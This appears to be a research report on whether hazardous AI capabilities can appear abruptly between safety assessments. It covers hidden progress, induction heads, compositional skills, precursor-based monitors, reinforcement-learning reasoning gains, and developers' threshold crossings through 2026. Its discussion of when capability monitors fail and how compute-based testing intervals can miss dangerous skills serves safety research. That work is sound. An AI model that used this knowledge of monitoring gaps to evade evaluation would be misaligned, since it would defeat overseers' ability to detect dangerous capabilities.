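Networks can also stall and then improve suddenly when they have nothing to memorise. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a problem called sparse parity, using fresh examples at every training step. For example, each input might be a row of 50 coin flips, labelled by whether the number of heads among three particular flips is even or odd. The network has to discover which three. A network that has identified only two of them still can't do better than guessing, because the third flip changes the answer half the time. Finding some of the three flips therefore improves neither accuracy nor loss.

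Most of the network designs in the study stayed near 50% error for a long time and then improved rapidly. The researchers found that the networks were making progress before the error fell, because the first adjustments are slightly larger for the relevant flips than for the irrelevant ones, and training then amplifies the difference. They could detect this progress by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values, even while loss and accuracy stayed flat. They also saw no early successes in a million runs, whereas a blind search through the 19,600 possible trios would sometimes have succeeded early by luck. For an idealised network and a problem with many inputs, they proved that the error stays at or above 49% for almost all the time before success.

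A dangerous skill would behave like sparse parity if no result improved until every ingredient was right. Counting completed steps would then give no warning, because the model would not have completed any. The attacks on AISI's cyber ranges are different, because a model that completes 11 of 32 steps has made visible progress. A single step in an attack might still resemble sparse parity if, for instance, it required an exploit that works only when several details are right at once. Barak and colleagues experimented only on small synthetic problems, and left open how often real problems in language or programming contain parity-like tasks.

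### Induction heads

The best-documented sudden change in language models is in their ability to use earlier text. An attention head is a component that lets a model draw on earlier tokens in a text. Two heads in different layers can work together to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again. The second head is called an induction head. If "Dursleys" has appeared a few times early in a Harry Potter book, this copying helps a model complete "Durs" with "leys".

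*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4 in models with more than one layer, then stayed level. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the change was broad enough to leave a visible bump in the overall loss curve. Loss is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump.

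The team also tested whether the heads caused the improvement. Ordinary one-layer models, which can't form the pair of heads, showed no such jump. When the researchers altered the design so that a single layer was enough, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models built only from attention layers took away almost all of their in-context learning. The evidence for the largest models is only correlational, because the team did not remove the heads from them. The match in timing is also weaker evidence for those models, because the team had only about 15 snapshots from each run. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the formation of an induction head in a simplified model to 19 quantities and finds that three of them drive the drop in loss. Training only those three produced an induction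 head in much the same way.

Training a model of fixed size on twice as much text takes twice as much compute, so the entire change could happen between two tests even under OpenAI's old policy of testing at every doubling of compute. The change happens about 1–2% of the way through a large model's training, and in-context learning ends up at about the same level in models of very different sizes, so a developer who compared only finished models would not notice it.

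Testing a model partway through training would catch some changes of this kind. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, points out that if a skill can appear after slightly more training, good results on these tests offer limited assurance about the finished model. It also notes that a skill can appear suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually, as happened in the grokking experiments.

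### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

If networks learn individual skills suddenly, the smooth scaling laws for loss need an explanation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer one based on three assumptions. Knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. Networks learn the most frequently useful pieces first. And usefulness follows a power law, so that if k is a piece's place in the order, it helps with a share of predictions

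pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1),

where α is a positive constant.

Suppose the loss on a prediction is b until the network has learned the piece it needs, and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n pieces then has an average loss of

L(n) = a + (b − a) × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …).

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that need a piece the network still lacks. Adding up a power law from n onwards gives roughly a constant times n^−α, so

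L(n) ≈ a + constant × n^−α.

If each piece takes up the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to the model's size, and the part of the loss above *a* falls as a power of that size. The network learns each piece abruptly, but each one affects such a small share of predictions that the total loss falls smoothly.

A similar argument applies to data. If a network needs τ examples of a piece to learn it, the network learns piece k once the training data contain about τ/pₖ predictions, so the number of pieces learned grows with the amount of data to the power 1/(α + 1).

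Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 in Pythia, a family of open language models. Suppose that, between two assessments, a developer uses four times as much compute to train a model twice as large on twice as much data. With that α, the formulas imply that the loss above its floor would fall by only 5% or 6%, while the number of pieces would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2. The old model would have lacked nearly half of the new model's skills, and the loss curve would not show which ones.

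A developer could also use the model to forecast when a skill should appear, if it could estimate how often the skill helps to predict the training text and knew from other skills how many examples a network needs (τ). With an invented τ of 1,000, a skill that helps with one token in ten billion would need 10 trillion tokens. If the developer added text that made the skill ten times as common, one trillion would be enough. A change in the training data could therefore make a hazardous skill appear earlier without more compute.

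Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on a mix of 500 parity problems, some of which appeared far more often than others. The average loss fell smoothly as they increased data or model size, while the loss on each problem dropped suddenly, roughly in order of frequency. The pattern was less clear in language. They tested Pythia models of 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens. Loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. This could be because most predictions draw on many pieces, but the researchers conceded that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, because the researchers had only one training run at each size.

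They then grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions by which parts of the network each prediction seemed to use. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, and the theory implies −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but only weak evidence for it.

Michaud and colleagues also assumed that networks learn each piece independently, although they thought some pieces might depend on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) replaces this assumption with a "Domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off learning the next. The two models make different predictions about how loss should improve with training time relative to model size, and published scaling results seem closer to the Domino prediction. But both models fail when α equals 1, where they predict no scaling with model size.

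When a hazardous skill has many pieces, a model acquires them over a wide range of scales if they are far apart in the learning order, and almost at once if they are close together. In the first case, a test that scores each piece separately will show steady progress. In both cases, the model can't perform the complete skill until it acquires the rarest essential piece, so it could have nearly everything it needs for an attack and still fail every time.

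### Skills made of other skills

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied tasks that need several abilities together. They trained an image generator on simple shapes that varied in form, colour and size. The training images included large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. The researchers then asked the model for combinations it had never seen.

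The model learned to draw combinations that differed from a training image in one respect at around the 20th pass through the data. It learned to draw a small blue triangle, which differed in two, suddenly at around the 40th. The researchers scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its form, colour and size were right. The model was slow to learn to change the colour, which kept the product low even when the other two probabilities were high. The average of the three probabilities rose smoothly, which made it look as though the model was steadily learning to draw the triangle.

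They described the effect with a simple formula. Suppose a task needs n sub-skills, and a model has the same chance p of learning each one at every training step. If it learns them independently and never forgets them, the chance that it has the complete skill after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

The table gives this chance when p is 1%.

| Training steps | One sub-skill | Four sub-skills | 32 sub-skills |
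|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 16% | Almost 0% |
| 200 | 87% | 56% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 82% | 20% |
| 400 | 98% | 93% | 56% |
| 500 | 99% | 97% | 81% |

Across many training runs, the share with the complete 32-part skill would rise from 5% at about step 240 to 50% at about step 382, a 1.6-fold increase in training. The same rise for a single sub-skill takes more than a 13-fold increase. The complex skill's rise takes more steps (142, compared with 64 for the sub-skill), but it is much more abrupt as a ratio, which is the measure that matters to developers who set their testing intervals as multiples of compute.

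Adding sub-skills also delays the complete skill only slightly. A 64-part skill would reach 50% at about step 451, only 69 steps after the 32-part one. Okawa and colleagues infer that a model which has learned many basic abilities could gain many skills that combine them in quick succession. A model's failure at a long hazardous task is therefore less reassuring if the model already has most of the required sub-skills.

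The formula needs strong assumptions, though. Real sub-skills differ in difficulty, and in the team's experiment one slow sub-skill delayed the overall skill. Okawa and colleagues also tried photographs of faces, varying gender, smile and hair colour, and found the same order of learning, with an exception that they attributed to imbalanced data. They warned against applying their conclusions directly to large modern models.

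In another experiment, the image generator learned to change colour after seeing about ten images of a large blue circle, but it learned to change form only once the number of large red triangles passed a threshold. The researchers suggested that, to keep a model from learning something dangerous, developers might not have to remove every harmful example from the training data, as long as the remainder stayed below the threshold. But developers would have to know the threshold, and a small change in the data could cross it.

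### When scattered facts connect

Lubana and colleagues argue that several skills can appear at once because they rely on the same underlying structure. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language with its own grammar and rules about which words make sense together. In English, for example, a telephone can ring but it can't walk. The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, objects and verbs fit together, and soon afterwards it got better at unscrambling sentences and at writing sentences from given words. At around 10,000 steps it began to learn which descriptions suited which things, including pairs it had never seen.

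The researchers used percolation theory, which describes how scattered points join up, to explain the last change. Each thing and each property is a dot, and a line connects any two that the model has seen together. If the model has read about men who walk, men who are stoic and lawyers who walk, a path runs from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic", and the model can infer that a lawyer may be stoic. When there are few lines, the dots form small clusters. Once the number of lines passes a critical point, many of these clusters join into a large one, and the model can make inferences across it.

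For E things and K properties, the critical number of lines is about √(E × K). Each category in the experiment had 90 things and 1,800 properties, so the critical number is about 400 lines, or 0.25% of the 162,000 possible pairs. The theory predicts that the cluster grows steadily beyond that point, so performance should start to rise there without jumping. Du and colleagues found similar turning points, after which scores climbed gradually.

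The theory also predicts that if the number of properties goes up fourfold, the model will need twice as much training before it starts to generalise, and it did in the researchers' tests. But the delay in learning to unscramble the affected sentences grew with the number of properties to the power 1.5, so a fourfold increase would mean eight times as much training. Lubana and colleagues could not explain this exponent, which rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of things. A hazardous skill is more like unscrambling than like the structure underneath it, so even a theory that correctly predicts when a model learns the structure may get the timing of the skill wrong.

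Shared structure would also make hazardous skills less independent, whereas the earlier calculation with 20 such skills assumed independent forecast errors. If several of those skills depended on one structure, a model might gain none of them for a long time and then most of them within a single assessment interval. However, testers could watch for the structure itself. So far, the evidence comes only from the artificial language. Lubana and colleagues suggested looking next for similar structures in Pythia's saved training snapshots.

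### The same recipe, different skills

In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the random seed alone could decide whether a small model ended up with the skill or mostly without it. All of the accounts above leave out this variation, because they treat models of the same size as if they all had a skill or all lacked it. If a plot shows only one model at each size, the curve looks smooth as long as successive models all have the skill or all mostly lack it, and jumps when the next model differs from the one before.

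Chance can therefore cause a developer to miss the point at which models gain a dangerous skill. Suppose 30% of training runs at one model size produce the skill, and 50% do at the next size up. If the developer trains one model at each size and the results are independent, there is a 35% chance that the smaller model lacks the skill and the larger one has it. There is also a 15% chance of the reverse, which might lead the developer to conclude wrongly that the skill was disappearing.

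The change would be more abrupt for skills with several parts. If a hazardous skill needs five sub-skills and each appears independently in 60% of runs, only about 8% of runs produce all five. If each appears in 90% of runs, about 59% do. The experiments don't show whether sub-skills vary independently in large models. A developer that trains one frontier model at a time can't tell from its results whether a hazardous skill is missing only by chance.

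### Forecasting from precursors

Hidden progress is useful to a tester only if it appears early enough and rarely gives a false alarm. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this with induction heads, which copy repeated text. An induction head needs an earlier head that looks back at the previous token, so the formation of that earlier head is a natural precursor, meaning a measurable change that comes before the ability. Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random seeds, and recorded when the precursor crossed a fixed level and when each model became good at copying.

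The models acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so if Howe had stopped them all at step 6,500, some would have had it and others would not. The models developed the precursor in almost the same order as the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 is a perfect match). The precursor gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of training. An alarm set at the best possible level of training loss had the same correlation but a median warning of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it was happening.

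Howe used half the runs to set a 300-step forecast window, and the ability appeared within that window in all 15 other runs. The same rule, fixed in advance, then succeeded in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 with a different language.

To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not acquire the ability. Ten were trained on text with no repetition, so they could not learn copying from it, and five had only one layer. The precursor raised no false alarms in these models. Howe then designed a harder language in which looking back at the previous token was useful for other reasons. The precursor formed in all ten blocked runs with this language, and the simple rule gave a false alarm each time.

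Howe fixed the rule by also requiring a small early improvement in copying at the same moment. The combined rule gave no false alarms in either language, and in the harder one it warned a median of 1,900 steps ahead. This worked because Howe already understood how the ability forms and could check each part. A team that watched a single internal signal for a hazardous skill could easily mistake a component with many harmless uses for a sign that the skill was about to appear.

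The length of the warning also depended on how Howe trained the models. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, lengthened the gap between precursor and ability by a factor of 2.27, and halving the number of examples per step lengthened it by a factor of 2.35. The alarm's timing varied much less when measured as a proportion of the time to the ability. Across 80 runs, the median was 84%, so the ability typically followed after 19% more training. Howe then tested a rule based on this proportion, without adjusting it, at a new learning rate, and it succeeded in all five runs.

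Catching a warning that short requires very frequent checks. A developer that looked for the precursor each time training doubled would have only about a one-in-four chance of checking after the precursor appeared but before the ability did. If it checked at every fourfold increase, the chance would be about one in eight. Checks inside a training run can be cheap and frequent, but a full assessment with human experts can't.

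In three families of public language models, the precursor came before the ability, but these models don't establish the precise timing. OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had the precursor but not the ability after training on a billion tokens. It had the ability by the next snapshot Howe examined, at 21 billion tokens. All five Pythia models acquired the ability at the same token count, so Howe could not use them to test whether the precursor predicts differences in timing between runs.

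Howe does not claim the method is ready for frontier models. It requires a known precursor, and nobody has found one for most worrying capabilities. Berti and colleagues note that researchers have yet to test most of the 137 abilities in the 2022 catalogue for an internal mechanism. Developers also train each frontier model only once, so they have no comparison runs in which a capability was blocked from forming. Howe considers a library of such runs the most practical step a large developer could take.

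A monitor that worked with one training recipe could also fail with a new one. In 466 earlier grokking runs, Howe found that the monitor best at avoiding false alarms gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning under ordinary training. It lost almost all of that warning time when Howe altered the training in ways that changed how the networks' weights grew.

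## Can a new training method raise capability faster than compute suggests?

Howe's monitor lost most of its warning time when the training recipe changed, and most forecasts from scaling curves also rely on the recipe staying much the same. In 2024, frontier developers changed the recipe when they began to train language models to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of giving it text to imitate. Scores in mathematics and coding rose sharply with little added training compute, so a testing rule tied to that compute could easily have missed the change.

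### How the training works

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company trained R1-Zero. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and used only reinforcement learning, with no human-written examples of reasoning.

Each training step uses 32 questions whose answers a computer can check, such as maths problems with a definite result or programming problems with test cases. The model writes 16 answers to each question, each with a chain of thought before the final result. A program then rewards each answer for being correct and for following the required format, but does not judge the reasoning.

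An answer's reward counts only in comparison with the other answers to the same question. If an answer has reward r, its advantage is

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 follow the format, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, but limits how much the model can change in one step. Over thousands of steps, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result, become more common.

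If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they don't differ in correctness, so the model learns nothing about how to solve it. If the model gets a question right once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 answers has about a 15% chance of including at least one right answer. At once in a thousand, the chance is 1.6%. Training therefore has to start from successes the model already produces occasionally.

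The trained model also uses more computation when it answers, which does not count as training compute. R1-Zero's chains of thought grew longer throughout training, although the reward did not depend on length. Users can add more computation by sampling many answers and taking the most common one.

### The first results

OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, an early version of o1, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training. The scores below are for a single attempt at each question.

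| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths for top high-school students) | 9% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science), all questions | 51% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 60% | 93% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40% | 65% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 62% | 69% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88% | 91% |

The maths score rose about eightfold, while the biology score rose by less than eight points. ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on abstract puzzles, found only modest gains on its own test. A developer who knew a new method was coming would still have had to find out which skills it improved.

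OpenAI also published curves in which o1's AIME score rose smoothly with the logarithm of compute, both for reinforcement learning and for answering. The jump from 9% to 74% is therefore between two models, and OpenAI could have seen a gradual rise internally. More compute at answer time raised the score further, to 83% when taking the most common of 64 answers and to 93% when using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000.

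R1-Zero made a similar gain within one training run. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in 10,400 steps, which took 512 GPUs just over eight days. Two changes during the run looked sudden. The score and the length of the answers jumped at step 8,200 because the team doubled the maximum answer length at that step. The model also began to use the word "wait" much more often after step 8,000, usually when reconsidering its work, and the longer limit may explain part of that increase.

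### Why a compute interval can miss it

The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported that pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.7 million hours on the same type of GPU, so the reinforcement learning added roughly 4% to that. Under OpenAI's old rule of testing at every doubling of effective compute, a 4% increase in raw compute would not have come close to triggering a test. The rule also called for tests after major algorithmic breakthroughs, but someone would have had to recognise the training method as one. Anthropic's six-month limit on improvements after pretraining would not have forced a test within the eight days of training.

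Developers have since used far more compute for this stage. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) cites a more than tenfold increase from o1 to its successor o3, and a similar one from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Figures for 2026 are harder to find. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic showed METR its training compute in each domain. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

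A compute rule is most likely to miss a training method while the method is new and uses little compute. Raw compute becomes a better guide to reinforcement learning as it takes a larger share of the total. If reinforcement learning starts at 4% of pretraining compute, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only about a third. Another tenfold increase multiplies the total by about 3.6, which exceeds OpenAI's old twofold interval but not Anthropic's fourfold one.

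Almost a year after o1's release, Epoch AI expressed the early gain in compute by estimating how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's models against their pretraining compute and read off the compute that corresponded to o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, this was about nine times what GPT-4o had used. Across two model families and three maths and science benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the models' compute.

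Effective compute grows ninefold in what Anthropic calls a normal year, so a tenfold gain is slightly more than a year of progress. A gain of that size would raise a hazardous skill from 5% to 28% on the flatter of the two curves from the interval calculations, and to over 95% on the steeper one. Anthropic's measure of effective compute would not have recorded such a gain, because it covered only pretrained models.

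The tenfold figure is rough because Epoch AI had few models to work with and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. The figure also includes the effect of longer answers. A comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking suggested that the training and the longer answers each contributed roughly a factor of three. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

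### Did the trend itself change?

A new training method can produce a single gain, after which progress returns to its old pace, or it can make all later progress faster. The longest relevant record is METR's time horizons for software tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks and fitted trends from different starting dates. The last column converts each trend's doubling time into growth over six months.

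| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 1.9 times |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 2.6 times |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 4.1 times |

The trend is faster when measured from a later starting date. Part of the speed-up came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. On the old tasks, the last two doubling times were 165 and 109 days.

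None of these periods begins exactly when reasoning models arrived. AISI used METR's data from o1-preview onwards to calculate a doubling time of about 4.2 months for the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, close to the rate it found for cyber tasks. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

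Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for a break more formally. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress, then checks how well each curve predicts results from the following six months. Three of the measures accelerated: Epoch's capability index, METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best across these three. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But on each measure alone, several other accelerating curves did about as well, so the data don't show whether there was one break or a gradual speed-up.

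A single jump can easily look like a faster trend. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months for two years and also quadruples once in the middle. Its average doubling time over the two years would be about 4.4 months, although the underlying pace never changed. Epoch AI's two lines allow for both effects, but they depend on a small number of models.

Some evidence also supports a single steady exponential. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* argues that an exponential fits much better than a straight line or a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. But the comparison used models released up to March 2025, when few reasoning models existed, and did not include a trend with a break. Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, followed a single straight line with no acceleration. However, the tasks allow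 a model only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions that recent training has targeted, and the record includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Some of the speed-up may be an artifact of the time-horizon scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are not much harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimates a time horizon of about 6 minutes for GPT-4o and about 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, so leading models passed through much of this easier range just as reasoning models appeared.

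But the scale can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch's capability index and the maths benchmarks don't depend on it. Progress also stayed fast beyond 30 minutes. METR's estimate rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling about every 113 days. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5.

Measurement error affects the doubling times less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human completion times changed the doubling times by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The strongest models also came close to exhausting the task set. METR warned in March 2026 that its results were becoming more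 sensitive to the choice of analysis, and it considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable on that set.

On balance, the evidence suggests that progress in coding and mathematics did accelerate from about the time reasoning models appeared. The evidence on the cause is much weaker because, as Epoch AI points out, developers increased reinforcement learning, answer-time compute and the use of written reasoning within the same few months. Using more of the same training method also did not always bring another leap. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that larger reinforcement-learning runs could take models to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress that year had involved no very large jumps.

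The acceleration may also be limited to skills that a computer can check. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A program can check whether an exploit works far more easily than whether a laboratory protocol does. Reinforcement learning could therefore speed up cyber skills much more than biological ones, so a developer can't assume that the same interval between assessments suits both.

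### Creating ability or bringing it out

Testers of base models, which have finished pretraining but not reinforcement learning, need to know where the ability that appears after reinforcement learning comes from. Yue, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given many. This happened in maths, coding and visual reasoning.

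A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on one attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But with 50 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained model would solve only the first. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They found that training on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, could add new abilities.

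Two replies from 2025 dispute this. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues objected that a base model given many attempts can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. When they required the reasoning to be right too, the trained models kept their advantage even with many attempts. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. Short training runs on narrow tasks may therefore understate what the method can add, though results from a small model are limited evidence about frontier models.

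If reinforcement learning only brings out existing ability, a developer can learn a lot by giving the base model many attempts at a task. A base model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. The developer could treat that success as a warning that training might make the skill reliable, but this requires an easy way to check each attempt. If training creates new ability, even a million failures by the base model would not rule out success after training, so the developer would need to test the trained model.

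On long tasks, the two views can lead to the same result. Suppose a base model completes each step of a 32-step attack half the time, with no retries. It would then complete the whole attack about once in four billion attempts, so no affordable test would record a success. If training only makes the model more reliable, raising its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the attack 19% of the time. Every step was within the base model's ability, but a tester who looked only at complete attacks would see a new capability. Testing the steps separately would warn of this kind of gain, but not of one that depends on a step the base model could never do.

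### Forecasting the gains

Khatri and colleagues found that the gains from a fixed recipe can be quite predictable. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement-learning experiments and described how the pass rate on held-out problems, R, rises with compute, C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If R₀ is 10%, A is 70%, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate would be 22% after 2,500 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000 and 58% after 40,000. The team's largest run, at 100,000 GPU-hours, closely followed the curve they had fitted to its earlier part.

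A developer could use such curves to decide when to test during a long run. But a curve fitted to the old recipe can't predict what a better one will reach, because some changes to the recipe raised the ceiling, while others mainly changed how quickly a model approached it. For example, nobody could have predicted R1-Zero's jump at step 8,200 from the earlier steps without knowing that the team would double the length limit. The curves also describe the average over problems like those in training, so a hazardous skill that the training doesn't target could follow a different curve.

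### Method and scale in other advances

Reasoning training grew out of a change to prompts that used no training compute. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised a GPT-3 model's score on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Testing the model without those words would have badly underestimated what it could do. ARC Prize describes o1 as applying the same idea of step-by-step reasoning during training as well as in use.

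Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly came from techniques applied after initial training, although larger initial training runs continued to help. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities at the company had improved about twice as fast over the past year as before, and that AI systems doing research work were probably the main reason the faster pace continued. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, and its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

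Cotra points out that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress has to come from better methods. In Anthropic's worked example, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year at double speed, instead of ninefold. If raw compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, instead of three times. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year, the top of Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 times the usual rate. In such a year, safety assessments scheduled by growth in raw compute would be as far apart in time as before, but twice the usual progress would happen between them.

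## Which danger thresholds did frontier models cross from 2024 to 2026, and was there warning?

Developers publish most of their verdicts on dangerous capabilities in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. Anyone can therefore compare a new model's classification with what the same company concluded about its previous model. A finding that a model is below a threshold counts as a warning only if the developer adds that the next model may cross it.

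In the table below, "measured" means the developer concluded from its tests that the model had reached the threshold. "Precaution" means the developer acted because it could not rule that out. CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Date | Model | Level | Measured or precaution? | Finding on the previous model | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1 (early version) | Biology, Medium | Measured | GPT-4o: Low | No |
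| Spring 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber, alert threshold only | Measured | Alert not reached | This was itself a warning |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN, stricter safeguards | Precaution | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: below, but the next model might not be | Yes |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology, High | Precaution | Earlier 2025 models: close to High | Yes |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN, critical level | Precaution, until Google ruled a crossing out | Gemini 2.5 Pro: alert not reached | No |
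| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber, High | Precaution | Below High, with High expected soon | Yes, by weeks |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber, restricted release | Measured ability, but no formal threshold | Claude Opus 4.6: no formal threshold | No |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | AI research | Not crossed | Claude Opus 4.6: not crossed | No crossing to warn of |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cyber, Critical | Measured | GPT-5.6 Sol: evidence against Critical | No |

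A higher risk rating can mean very little. OpenAI rated an early version of o1 Medium under its 2023 framework because it judged that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. About a month earlier, it had rated GPT-4o Low. But o1 did only slightly better than GPT-4o on biology questions, and a Medium rating did not block a release.

### Precautions and measured crossings

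An assessment gives a range of plausible values for a capability. The developer can rule out a crossing if the whole range lies below the threshold, and can confirm one if the whole range lies above it. When the threshold falls inside the range, the developer has to act without knowing whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each responded to such cases by adding safeguards.

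Suppose the danger threshold is 100 on a hypothetical scale. A developer estimates that one model scores 85, give or take 10. The highest plausible value is 95, so the developer rules out a crossing. It estimates that the next model scores 92, also give or take 10, which raises the highest plausible value to 102. The developer now has to add safeguards after a gain of only seven points. It might have to add them even without a gain if its tests became less informative. If the uncertainty on the first model grew to 20 points, for example, its highest plausible value would be 105.

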